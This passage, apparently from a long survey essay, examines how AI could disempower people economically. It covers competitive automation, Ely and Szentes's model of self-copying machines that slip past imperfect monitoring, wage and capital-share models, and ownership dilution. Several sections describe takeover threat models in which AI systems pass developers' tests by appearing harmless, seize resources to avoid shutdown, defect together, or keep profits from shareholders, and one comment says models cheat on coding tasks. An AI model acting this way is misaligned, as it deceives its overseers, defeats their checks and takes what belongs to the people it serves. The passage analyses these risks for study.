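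They identify four pressures on firms to automate. Close human supervision slows decisions, so firms that insist on it lose business. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers must obey wage and safety laws and pay social contributions for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI. And people stop preparing for work they expect to disappear. Students who think AI will take over accounting choose other subjects, which leaves firms with fewer accountants to hire and another reason to automate.

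Relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, could be hard to notice because economic growth would look excellent. Eventually, nearly all economic activity might consist of vast computing facilities doing calculations that no person understands and that serve no human purpose. In absolute disempowerment, people also struggle to meet basic needs, and markets move too fast for them to take part. Some things could remain plentiful, such as virtual worlds and drugs that produce pleasant moods. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

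Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI firms and supports everyone, people come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more firms and countries gain by evading it. They consider human extinction a plausible result and know of no concrete plan that would prevent it.

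The AI researcher Andrew Critch described an earlier version of this scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, software first helps managers and then replaces them, and firms that do not adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other. They and robotic manufacturers form a "production web" that can run without outside input. For a time it sells people many cheap goods, so nobody can easily prove harm in court. By the time people agree that it works against them, they depend on it and cannot shut it down. It then gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

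Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed, with the same ending each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off or another takes the lead. Stopping or correcting a single company might therefore achieve little. In the version with banks, some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Governments eventually find that a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify harms of this kind under "diffusion of responsibility" because no single creator of the technology is uniquely accountable.

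Christiano likewise expects states that slowed the shift to AI to fall behind quickly, both economically and militarily. He adds that people really would be getting richer for a while, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong.

The chain common to these accounts has four steps:

1. Firms replace people because their rivals do. AI has to be better value for whole jobs, counting the cost of its mistakes. If firms with human staff hold their market share, the pressure is weaker than these accounts assume.
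2. Automated firms come to trade mostly with each other. They need every link in their supply chains automated, so a supplier that cannot do without people, or sales that still depend on human customers, would show that the web has not closed.
3. States loosen their rules to keep up. This requires rivalry without an enforceable agreement, so a treaty that the main powers observe would break the chain, as would strict countries that prosper.
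4. People lose the means to reverse the change. A government that breaks up a major AI company while the economy carries on would show that it still has them.

Competition alone does not explain why people end up with nothing in Critch's story, so something must also change what the machines produce. An AI system that runs a company faithfully for its shareholders would have no reason to stop paying them. Boards might tell their AI chief executives to skip time-consuming consultations because no company can slow down alone, even if each board wishes they all would. But a company can act quickly and still pay dividends, and the example of the owner who spends 1% of her return suggests that paying them costs little.

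### Selection among machines

Ely and Szentes offer one explanation, using a model in which machines and a fixed supply of electricity produce output that can serve as either new machines or consumption goods. Each machine's software contains a number, *h*. The machine builds *h* new machines before it makes anything for people, and it copies its software onto every machine it builds.

Suppose there is electricity for 100 units of use, each machine lasts one period, and total output is

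4 × machines × 100 / (machines + 100).

One hundred machines then produce 200 units, or 2 each. With *h* = 1, each machine replaces itself and makes one unit of consumption goods, which is the most that people can get. A copying error creates a machine with *h* = 1.1. It makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units for people, and its descendants inherit the error. Their number at first grows by 10% per generation, while the other machines only replace themselves. As the total number of machines rises, each gets less electricity and makes less. Growth stops at 300 machines, when each can make only its own replacement.

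In this equilibrium, people consume nothing, although they still own every firm and all the electricity. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero, so owning them earns people nothing. People can also unplug any machine they like, but they fail to stop the process because they cannot tell which machines to unplug.

If buyers could read *h* perfectly, prices could solve the problem. A machine that makes too many copies would sell for nothing, firms would give it less electricity, and it would die out. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient and stable outcome exists in this case. If buyers cannot read *h* perfectly, no efficient outcome is stable, however accurate the monitoring.

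Buyers are more likely to miss machines that make only slightly too many copies. Suppose they measure how many copies each machine makes, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and scrap all the offspring of any machine with a reading outside the normal range. If the probability of an error falls linearly to zero at that limit, buyers catch a machine that makes 5% too many copies one time in eight, which is often enough to make its line shrink. They catch one that makes 1% too many only one time in 200, so its line still grows by about half a percent per generation.

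The result therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the largest ones are vanishingly rare. If errors close to the limit were as common as any others, buyers who scrapped every suspicious line would also stop the machine that makes 1% too many copies. The model also assumes that people cannot modify the software and that each machine passes on its own version, which matters more in practice. Firms that install every copy from one checked original would remove most inherited errors, though they would also spread any fault in the original to every copy at once. The model is best read as a warning about machines that design or train their successors, where nobody holds a trusted original.

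### Force or fraud

In the last scenario, AI systems take resources they have no right to. Christiano argues in the second half of his essay that training could produce such systems. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence for itself would perform well to win trust. Tests for good behaviour might even favour it if it is better than other systems at appearing harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider the possibilities that someone deliberately releases a dangerous agent or that automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards.

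1. Some systems seek influence and pass their developers' tests. If outside investigators can reliably find such tendencies, and developers can remove them, the process stops here.
2. These systems obtain positions from which they could do damage, for example in finance, policing or the army. They need access without effective human checks. Operators who can run these services by hand would be a sign that they do not have it.
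3. Many systems fail or defect together, perhaps during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack. They have to share a weakness or a motive. If failures stay local and people repair them, this step has not happened.
4. People cannot take back what they have lost. Courts that recover stolen assets, and soldiers who still carry out human orders, would show that they can.

Christiano's early examples are modest, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears, or a law-enforcement system that seizes resources to avoid being switched off. He worries that if people deal well with small incidents, there may be no medium-sized ones to warn them before a failure too large to repair. That failure might not involve visible violence. For example, military leaders could find that nobody carries out their orders.

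A reader's comment on Christiano's essay objects that accounts like his can mislead people into thinking that robot armies play no part. If people still commanded the stronger force, they could in principle take back firms and power stations by law or by arms. This also applies to the gradual scenarios, because they become permanent only when people can no longer enforce a decision to change course.

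### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers, for example, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička expects open conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost theirs, with different outcomes in the United States, China and the European Union. The "social singularity" is the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. If many people believed a forecast of disempowerment, their reactions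 could keep it from coming true.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they considered whether people would notice and stop the process. They argue that companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, that automated security forces could predict and suppress protest, and that countries that hold back may lose ground to those that do not. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

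The objection is strongest for the early stages. Screenwriters can bargain because studios need scripts, and soldiers can refuse orders because governments need soldiers. But a strike by people a firm has already replaced does not hurt the firm. Resistance could work well for some years and then quickly stop working, and neither side estimates how long it would work. The chances of undoing the damage afterwards also vary by scenario.

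| Scenario | Who holds title | Who decides | Is the law broken? | How reversible is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners reinvest nearly everything | A few people | Those people | No | Easily, through spending, gifts or taxes, while machines still follow instructions |
| Owners on paper | People | AI systems | Not necessarily, though deceiving owners may be fraud | Only while people can check decisions and manage without the systems |
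| AI systems with their own money | AI systems, or people acting for them | AI systems | Depends on whether the law lets them own property | Fairly easily while banks and courts can freeze or seize assets |
| Competition leaves people out | Mostly people and companies | Firms and states at first, increasingly through AI systems | Mostly not | Needs joint action by rivals, and becomes harder as dependence grows |
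| Force or fraud | People, until AI systems seize assets or ignore titles | AI systems | Yes | Small thefts can be undone, but a successful takeover probably cannot |

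## Working out what people could still earn by working

Most people live mainly on wages, so their income would depend heavily on what their work was worth once machines could do it too. Wages could fall, or they could stay the same while output grew far beyond them, which would also shrink workers' share. Suppose output is 100 and workers earn 60 of it. If wages stay at 60 while output grows by 10% a year, output reaches 1,000 after about 24 years and the labour share drops from 60% to 6%.

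### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out how an economy could end up in this position. He assumes that machines can do every kind of work given enough compute (computing capacity and the energy to run it), though some jobs need far more than others. He also assumes that enough extra compute could make up for the lack of a human touch in jobs where customers value it, such as therapy, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

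Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount and the value stay bounded, as in hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps academic economics.

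Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Suppose only people repaired power lines while machines did everything else. As the rest of the economy grew, the fixed number of repairers would limit further growth, and each additional repair would become more valuable. At some point, using compute for repairs would produce more value than using it for anything else, so firms would automate repairs too.

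In an example with invented numbers, an economy has 100 workers and needs two kinds of bottleneck work, planning and repairs. Output is √(planning × repairs), and each worker can do one unit of either. Without machines, 50 people do each job, output is 50, and everyone earns 0.5.

Machines then learn both jobs. One unit of compute replaces a planner, and four units replace a repairer. All 100 people now do repairs, where each of them saves the most compute, so together they are worth 400 units. The economy produces most if it devotes half of these combined resources to each job, which gives

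Output = (compute + 400) / 4.

This holds once there are at least 400 units of compute.

| Compute | 400 | 3,600 | 39,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wage per worker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labour share | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Each additional unit of compute now adds the same quarter of a unit of output. When only people could do repairs, extra planning was of little use without more repairers. Once compute can do both jobs, the economy can grow without more people. Restrepo proves the same result for any economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling every kind of work doubles output.

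A worker's wage settles at what the compute needed to replace her would produce elsewhere. For example, if replacing a repairer would take four units of compute, each of which could produce a quarter of a unit of output elsewhere, she earns one unit of output. An employer who had to pay more would use machines, and one who offered less would lose her to a competitor. But firms leave supplementary work to people only when those people earn less than it would cost to replace them, so a job can remain unautomated because it pays badly.

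The labour share tends to zero because compute keeps growing, while the amount of compute that human work can save does not. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all of today's computers, and 10^54 for what computers might reach in the long run. Even at the higher estimate for a brain, eight billion brains together would perform only about 10^28 operations per second.

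### Whether wages would fall too

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without any automation. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, then with constant returns they would produce as much there as they earned before automation. But a competitive market already puts workers where they add most to output, so the move cannot raise total output. They must therefore have been adding, and earning, at least as much outside the zone. In the example, the wage doubled from 0.5 to 1.

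This claim is about total wages, so some workers could still lose. The comparison is with a world that had no automation, but today's wages already reflect a good deal of it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation.

The example supports their doubt. Suppose machines can plan but cannot repair. With 3,600 units of compute for planning and 100 people doing repairs, output is 600. Each worker earns 3 because repairs are scarce. Once machines can also do repairs, output rises to 1,000 and the wage falls to 1. Workers still earn twice as much as they would without machines, but they have lost two-thirds of their pay.

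Restrepo describes such losses himself. If machines could do the work but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although pay in some trades may dip. If compute is plentiful and new abilities arrive suddenly, pay in a trade can drop abruptly once machines can do its last remaining task.

The claim about total wages depends on three assumptions: competition makes employers pay workers what they add to output, returns to scale are constant, and compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Thompson and colleagues question the assumption about pay, because shareholders of AI firms might gain enough political power to change how income is divided. The assumption about scarce inputs looks weakest, because a zone without AI would also need land, water and energy, and would have to outbid the machine economy for them.

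Restrepo acknowledges this problem but replies that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise. Korinek's example, in which people and machines share a fixed factor such as land, supports this. When two machines, each four times as productive as a person, join an economy of one person, output rises from 1 to 3. The person's wage falls from 1/2 to 1/6, but the wage and the rent together rise from 1 to 5/3. The increase helps people who own land but not those who have only their work to sell.

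People could also lose access to tools. *Wages under superintelligence* describes a case in which AI gets more out of every piece of equipment than people do and prices them out of renting it. A builder who can no longer afford to rent a crane or a van would earn only what she can produce with her bare hands. Even economists who take Restrepo's model seriously are unsure what will happen to wages. Of two who discussed it on Empiricrafting, one put the chance that real wages will be higher a century after full automation at 71%, up from 70% before reading Restrepo's paper, and the other had no firm view.

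### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Many economists expect people to keep finding paid work because of comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain from trade when each specializes in what it can produce while giving up the least of everything else. Suppose a machine can make 100 parts or give 20 haircuts in an hour, while a person can make one part or give one haircut. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five parts for each haircut, while the person gives up only one. If a haircut trades for three parts, the person gets three parts for an hour's work instead of one, and the machine's owner gives up three parts for a haircut instead of five.

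The economist Noah Smith applies this argument to AI in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, an amount of compute can provide $1,000 worth of medical care, while a human doctor provides $200 worth in the same time. If that compute could do $2,000 worth of engineering instead, it makes sense to leave the patient to the doctor. Smith thinks this could hold however good AI becomes, as long as something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. A very rich society might then pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

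When Pethokoukis (2022) put the argument to Korinek in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek answered that comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but doesn't predict that people could live on what they receive. If there are enough machines to make parts and also give haircuts, nobody will pay a person more than five parts for a haircut. She then earns 40 parts in an eight-hour day. If food, rent and heating cost 30 parts a day, she can live on that. If demand from machines raises the price of land and energy until her needs cost 60 parts, she can no longer live on her work, even though she still gains from trade because she could make only eight parts a day by herself.

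A stable wage can therefore fall below subsistence when machines use land or energy needed to produce people's necessities and supply doesn't keep up. Smith accepts this, since people need energy as well, although only AI needs compute. He notes that agribusiness already takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. In a 2026 introduction to his essay, he recommends laws to limit data centres' use of energy and land.

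Smith hopes that the rising cost of chip factories will limit AI before energy does. But this may not protect people for long. As Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, people and machines can build more factories and chips but cannot make more land or minerals.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett's (2025) personal guess is that wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. He stresses that people might still live well on dividends, public support or charity.

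Comparative advantage also leaves out the losses that can arise when people and machines work together. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that future production might be organised around machines that think thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agreed that a person doing one step out of ten might slow down production or lower the quality of the whole product. An employer could then do better without her, even if she worked for very little.

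### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh model how wages could change as machines take over more tasks. They rank tasks by how much computation each requires. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. Production requires every task, whether people or machines do it.

Automating a task affects wages in two ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people, but the people who did that task now compete for the remaining ones. At first the productivity gain has the larger effect, so wages rise. As fewer tasks remain, competition for them outweighs that gain, and wages fall.

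This can happen well before full automation. In the model, workers lose their advantage over machines once the automated fraction of tasks reaches

capital / (capital + labour).

If there is as much capital as labour, measured by how much work each can do, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital, it happens when they can do about 91% of tasks. In one illustration with that much capital, wages rise steeply until machines can do more than 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%, a drop that no one could have predicted by extrapolating from the rise.

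Building more machines pushes back the point at which workers lose their advantage, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising, while output grows by about 2% a year |
| Full automation after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do the last tasks. Output eventually grows by 18% a year |
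| Full automation after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always need people | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 as investment catches up |

Under full automation, no rate of saving can prevent the fall, because a worker then earns only as much as a machine that does the same work. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, which drops to 0.5, the same wage their model gives for an economy with no automation. Workers would lose everything that automation had added to their pay. This is consistent with Restrepo's claim that full automation leaves total wages no lower than they would be without any machines, but wages can meet that condition and still fall well below today's.

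The outlook is worse if production also needs an input in fixed supply. Korinek and Suh add such an input to the slowest scenario and give its owners 10% of output. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and workers lose their advantage after 25, even though some tasks always need people. Each new machine adds less output than the one before, until building more is no longer profitable, and wages settle at a low level.

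Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that capital can reduce the labour share to zero only if adding more of it stays profitable however much there already is. Scarce land or machines that quickly become obsolete could prevent that. He is correct about land, and in Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed input the labour share stays above zero, but the scarcity that preserves workers' share also lowers their pay.

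In both models, wages can recover if AI speeds up research enough, because better technology raises the output of people as well as machines. Korinek and Suh expect rapid progress but also eventual shortages of fixed inputs, and they do not model which would prevail.

In a variant of the 20-year scenario, the government starts slowing automation in year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. Society loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. A milder possibility is that people prefer to keep some jobs human, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even if machines could do everything.

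### Services that people want from other people

This preference could cover far more than a few traditional roles. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift towards a "relational sector", which includes teaching, nursing, childcare and hospitality, where part of the value comes from the person providing the service. A doctor's job could belong to this sector even if the doctor only delivered the diagnosis and comforted the patient, while machines did the rest.

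Imas finds a precedent in farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food became cheaper, people spent more on other things because they could eat only so much. He cites estimates by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors. Overall, the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

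He also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. This suggests buyers value a connection with a particular person, at least when they buy art. It doesn't show what they would pay for a human nurse or bookkeeper, and in the interview Imas admits that economists lack the data to tell which jobs have this kind of value. He predicts only that the labour share won't fall to zero, not that it will hold up.

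Even a weak taste for human services could be enough to keep the labour share high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by Trammell, illustrates this with a formula for people's wellbeing:

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

*K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can contribute up to 10 points and human services at most 1. But as people get enough of the machine-made goods, the price of those goods falls faster than their quantity grows. If *L* stays at 1 while *K* rises from 1 to 5 and then to 10, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 9% to 52% and then to 99%.

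Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero. People may never get enough of some things that machines can provide, such as extra years of life. Armies, lawyers and advertisers need to outdo their rivals, so their demand for machines can keep growing too. New products can also absorb spending that might otherwise go to human work. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who predicts that people will one day have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they want and spend the rest of their money on singers. People became much richer, but they found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Wages in the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector come to less than 0.6% of output.

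Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who has access to far better machine-made entertainment might not go to a mediocre concert even if it were free. This gives more reason to doubt that performers could still earn money from their work than that nurses could, because patients have to spend time receiving care whether a person or a machine provides it.

All of this concerns what people want to buy, but their purchases may be only a small part of total spending. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg hires dancers and martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth invested in Meta. So far, investment has also created work, because building anything required people. If robots build the data centres, an owner who reinvests nearly everything will pay almost no wages.

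Trammell adds that people who never feel they have enough wealth will save more than others and eventually own most wealth, so their preferences will largely determine the labour share. Imas replies that most people do eventually feel they have enough, that returns on investment fall as capital becomes abundant, and that tycoons have often spent their fortunes on things such as libraries. Trammell grants that heirs and foundations have dispersed large fortunes in the past, but much longer lives could change that. Imas sees no reason to expect that AI systems making their own spending decisions would prefer dealing with people.

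People could still hire each other, but they would also need to buy food, energy and other goods from the machine economy. Suppose they receive 100 a year from capital and public transfers, and spend half of their total income on each other's services. Their wages would then also be 100, half of a total income of 200, and they would spend the other 100 on machine-made goods. If total output is 10,000, the labour share is 1%. If the income from capital and transfers stopped, half the remaining money would leave the human economy with each round of spending, and wages would shrink towards zero. People could still exchange services such as haircuts, but they would have nothing left to buy food with from the machines' owners.

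## Working out whether owning capital would keep people a share

If human work lost most of its value, people could still live on income from what they own. Someone who held a thousandth of all robots and data centres would have a claim to a thousandth of the income these produce, whatever her work was worth. This protects people in general only if most of them own something that earns money and people as a group keep their holdings while the economy grows.

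### Why capital could take nearly all income

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use when there aren't enough workers to hold them, and workers become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. When the rich accumulated capital, they lowered the return on it and raised wages, so the growth in inequality corrected itself.

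They compare capital to oases in a desert. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten oasis owners each earn 10 a year from selling water, and each then digs a second well. The amount of water for sale doubles and its price falls by 60%, so the owners together earn 80 instead of 100, and most of the benefit goes to everyone who drinks the water.

Good evidence supports this account of the past. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

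Robots that can do all work don't need human workers to be useful. If doubling their number lowers what each earns by only 10%, their owners' total income rises by 80%. Income from capital would then grow faster than wages, as in Restrepo's model, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

Albrecht's condition, that adding capital must always stay profitable, is hard to meet if machines quickly become obsolete. Investors want perhaps 3% to 5% a year to put off spending their money, so if AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, a new machine has to bring in about 33% to 35% of its price a year. If returns fell below that, investors would stop adding machines, and capital's share of income might stop rising at 70% or 80%. Workers would be far better off with a fifth of a very large output than with almost none of it, though most income would still go to owners.

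### Which owners would pull ahead

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander considers a simpler case, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice. Everyone then earns the same return, so each person's share of total wealth stays what it was when AI took over the work. People who started with nothing would still have nothing, unless they received money from elsewhere and saved some of it.

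Many people would start with no capital. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% own no stocks. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded stocks, while the poorer half own 1%. About half of that poorer group's wealth is real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or running robots. The land under it may not be worth much either, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

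Trammell and Patel expect wealth gaps between capital owners to widen, because some owners earn higher returns and save more than others. Fast-growing firms often stay private, which shuts out small investors. In the United States, private firms held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. New founders have so far displaced some old fortunes, but this would end once AI systems founded the new firms. Differences in saving matter even more over time. If two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year, but one reinvests 90% of those earnings and the other 50%, the first will be over 30 times richer than the second after 50 years.

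Attitudes to risk also affect who keeps a share. Suppose an investment is equally likely each year to triple or to become worthless. Anyone who puts everything into it will soon be ruined. If someone stakes half her wealth each year, a good year doubles her wealth and a bad year halves it, so it doesn't grow in the long run. If she stakes a quarter, a good year multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and a bad one by 0.75, for long-run growth of about 6% a year. The Kelly rule is a formula for finding the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, which here is a quarter. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly everything.

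Countries' incomes would diverge for similar reasons. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive. If labour no longer matters, a country's income per person will depend mainly on the capital it starts with. Oil or minerals could help, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have. In South Africa, they own about half.

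According to Trammell and Patel, most wealth will eventually belong to those who start rich, save nearly everything, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. An AI system could do all of this except start rich. It has no children or retirement to spend money on, and Trammell and Patel mention that AI agents may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. If AI systems are allowed to own capital, the argument that patient people's wealth grows faster than impatient people's also implies that patient AI systems' wealth would grow faster than people's.

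### What the argument takes for granted

Trammell and Patel explore what follows from Piketty's model once machines can do all the work, without taking a position on whether people's property rights would hold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises, but says some of those premises are unstated. They assume that people survive and remain the main holders of capital, that people invest sensibly even though AI far outthinks them, and that private property stays secure indefinitely and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. He thinks these assumptions are unlikely to hold, and that they matter far more than how people divide wealth among themselves.

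In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson similarly doubts that AI this capable would remain under human control and the property law of 2025. He also asks why anyone would care who owns the robots if they can satisfy every material desire. But machines that could feed everyone will do so only if whoever directs them chooses to, and on Imas's island the owners left most of their machines idle.

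One commenter on *on owning galaxies* argues that property rights might survive because AI companies train their models to follow a written specification that includes serving users well and obeying national law. If later models still follow such a document, they will uphold the existing order, and the rich people who run companies and governments have little reason to overturn it. Others reply that today's models already cheat on programming tasks, and that rules for a chatbot may not bind a system able to take whatever it likes. Whether AI systems would seize property depends partly on whether they are allowed to own any. But human ownership could shrink even if everyone respects property rights.

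### How ownership could dilute without theft

In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero because fast technological change creates new forms of capital, investors cannot buy a piece of all of them, and AI systems would be better than people at predicting which ones will be profitable. Capital passing to new owners, rapid growth and weak control over managers could add to the effect.

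The kinds of property that earn the most can change. Land was once the main form of wealth, but as industry grew, much of the new wealth came from factories and railways, which had hardly existed before. Someone who owns offices, farmland and shares in established firms today might likewise own few of the assets that earn the most in an automated economy. To buy those assets, they would need money and would have to know which ones to buy.

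An investor could try to avoid this problem by buying a little of everything, which is why Alexander recommends index funds. He notes that picking winners is risky, since the computing revolution did not enrich IBM and the internet did not enrich Yahoo. But an index fund holds companies already on the stock market. If most growth comes from new firms that pay for their own expansion, outsiders may have no chance to buy in until much of the growth is over. The shift of American corporate capital into private firms suggests this is already a problem for small investors.

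Owners of capital can also lose part of its value to AI systems through ordinary prices. Suppose people own every power station and sell electricity to AI systems for 10 a unit. One AI system can earn 10 from a unit, another 12 and a third 15, so the second keeps 2 and the third keeps 5. To capture those gains, the owners would have to know what each buyer could earn and charge it that amount. A feudal landlord came close to this because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. Nobody would know as much about an AI business that began last month. Owners lose value this way only if AI systems can keep what they earn.

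Leaks matter more in a fast-growing economy because they recur each time people invest and collect the proceeds, which could happen many times in a few years. What leaks out each time also becomes someone else's capital and earns a return.

Finally, shareholders depend on managers who know the business far better than they do, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. An investor with small stakes in a thousand firms also has little reason to watch any one of them closely. AI managers could take advantage of this to keep profits inside the company permanently, and shareholders would then own wealth they could never spend.

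### Whether landed aristocrats are a good comparison

Landed aristocrats are the main historical example of this kind of dilution. Before industrialisation they owned most of the productive property in Europe and ran its governments. Industry needed enormous investment, so they seemed well placed to own the factories too. Yet within a century or two they had become minor figures in most industrial countries, often without a revolution. Trammell and Patel describe this shift of wealth and power from a landowning aristocracy to a middle class that valued thrift and experiment.

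The comparison supports the claim that people who own nearly everything can lose their lead peacefully, but it is a weaker guide to how this would happen with AI. Industrialists were free people with scarce skills, and they could keep their profits. When an AI system does an industrialist's job, its owner collects the profits unless the system gains the right or the practical ability to keep them. Aristocrats also faced obstacles that modern investors do not. Family settlements often stopped an heir from selling the estate, which protected it from gambling debts but made it harder to sell land to buy railway shares.

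Landowners could do better this time. They fell behind before partly because land came to earn a much smaller share of total income. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to earn little for a long time, but think their share of income would presumably rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world. Korinek's model describes such a world, in which land or energy sites limit everything else. Families who kept their land until then would do very well, but they might have to turn down good offers for generations.

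Many descendants of aristocrats live more comfortably than their ancestors did, with central heating and antibiotics. Their families mainly lost their share of the economy, and with it their power.

### How fast the human share could shrink

Suppose people own all capital at the start and lose 1% of their remaining holdings to AI systems in every round. After *n* rounds they hold 0.99^n of the total, which is half after 69 rounds. Losing half takes 69 years if a round lasts a year, but less than six years if rapid growth shortens a round to a month.

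Even without further leaks, people's share can shrink if AI systems' capital grows faster than theirs. If AI systems start with 1% of capital and people own the rest, AI holdings have to grow by a factor 99 times as large as people's to catch up. The table compares several cases, again with invented rates.

| Case | Years until AI systems hold half | Human-held capital by then, as a multiple of its starting value |
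|---|---|---|
| People lose 1% of their holdings a year, while total capital grows 10% a year | 69 | about 360 |
| AI-held capital grows 20% a year, human-held 15% | 108 | about 3.6 million |
| AI-held capital grows 20% a year, human-held 5% | 34 | about 5.4 |
| AI-held capital grows 20% a year, human-held shrinks 2% | 23 | about 0.6 |

People lose half of all capital in every row, but they end up with less than they had only in the last row. The figure of 3.6 million is not a forecast, because an economy growing that fast would run out of land, energy or something else long before the century ended.

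The effect of the 1% leak also depends heavily on what the 1% is taken from. If AI systems take 1% of each year's new wealth, rather than 1% of everything people hold, the human share takes about 760 years to halve in an economy that grows by 10% a year. A small leak is therefore alarming only if it takes from people's existing holdings or if the economy grows extremely fast.

These calculations also assume that no capital returns to people. If 1% of human-held capital passed to AI systems each year, and taxes or trade returned 1% of AI-held capital to people, the human share would settle at one half. If 4% were returned, it would settle at four-fifths. People could therefore keep a share without preventing every loss, as long as they kept recovering some of the capital they had lost.

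### Losses inside companies that people own

People could lose output even if they kept every share, as in the hollow economy, where badly misdirected AI agents use up more than they add. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models the loss as a resource leak from work that people cannot afford to check:

leak = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent labour.

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agents pursue what people intend. The verifiable share is the fraction of agents' work that people can check at a reasonable cost. The leak then competes with people for output:

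net new capital = output − human consumption − leak − depreciation.

This implies that each unit of misdirected agent labour uses up one unit of output. The next table applies the two formulas to invented numbers.

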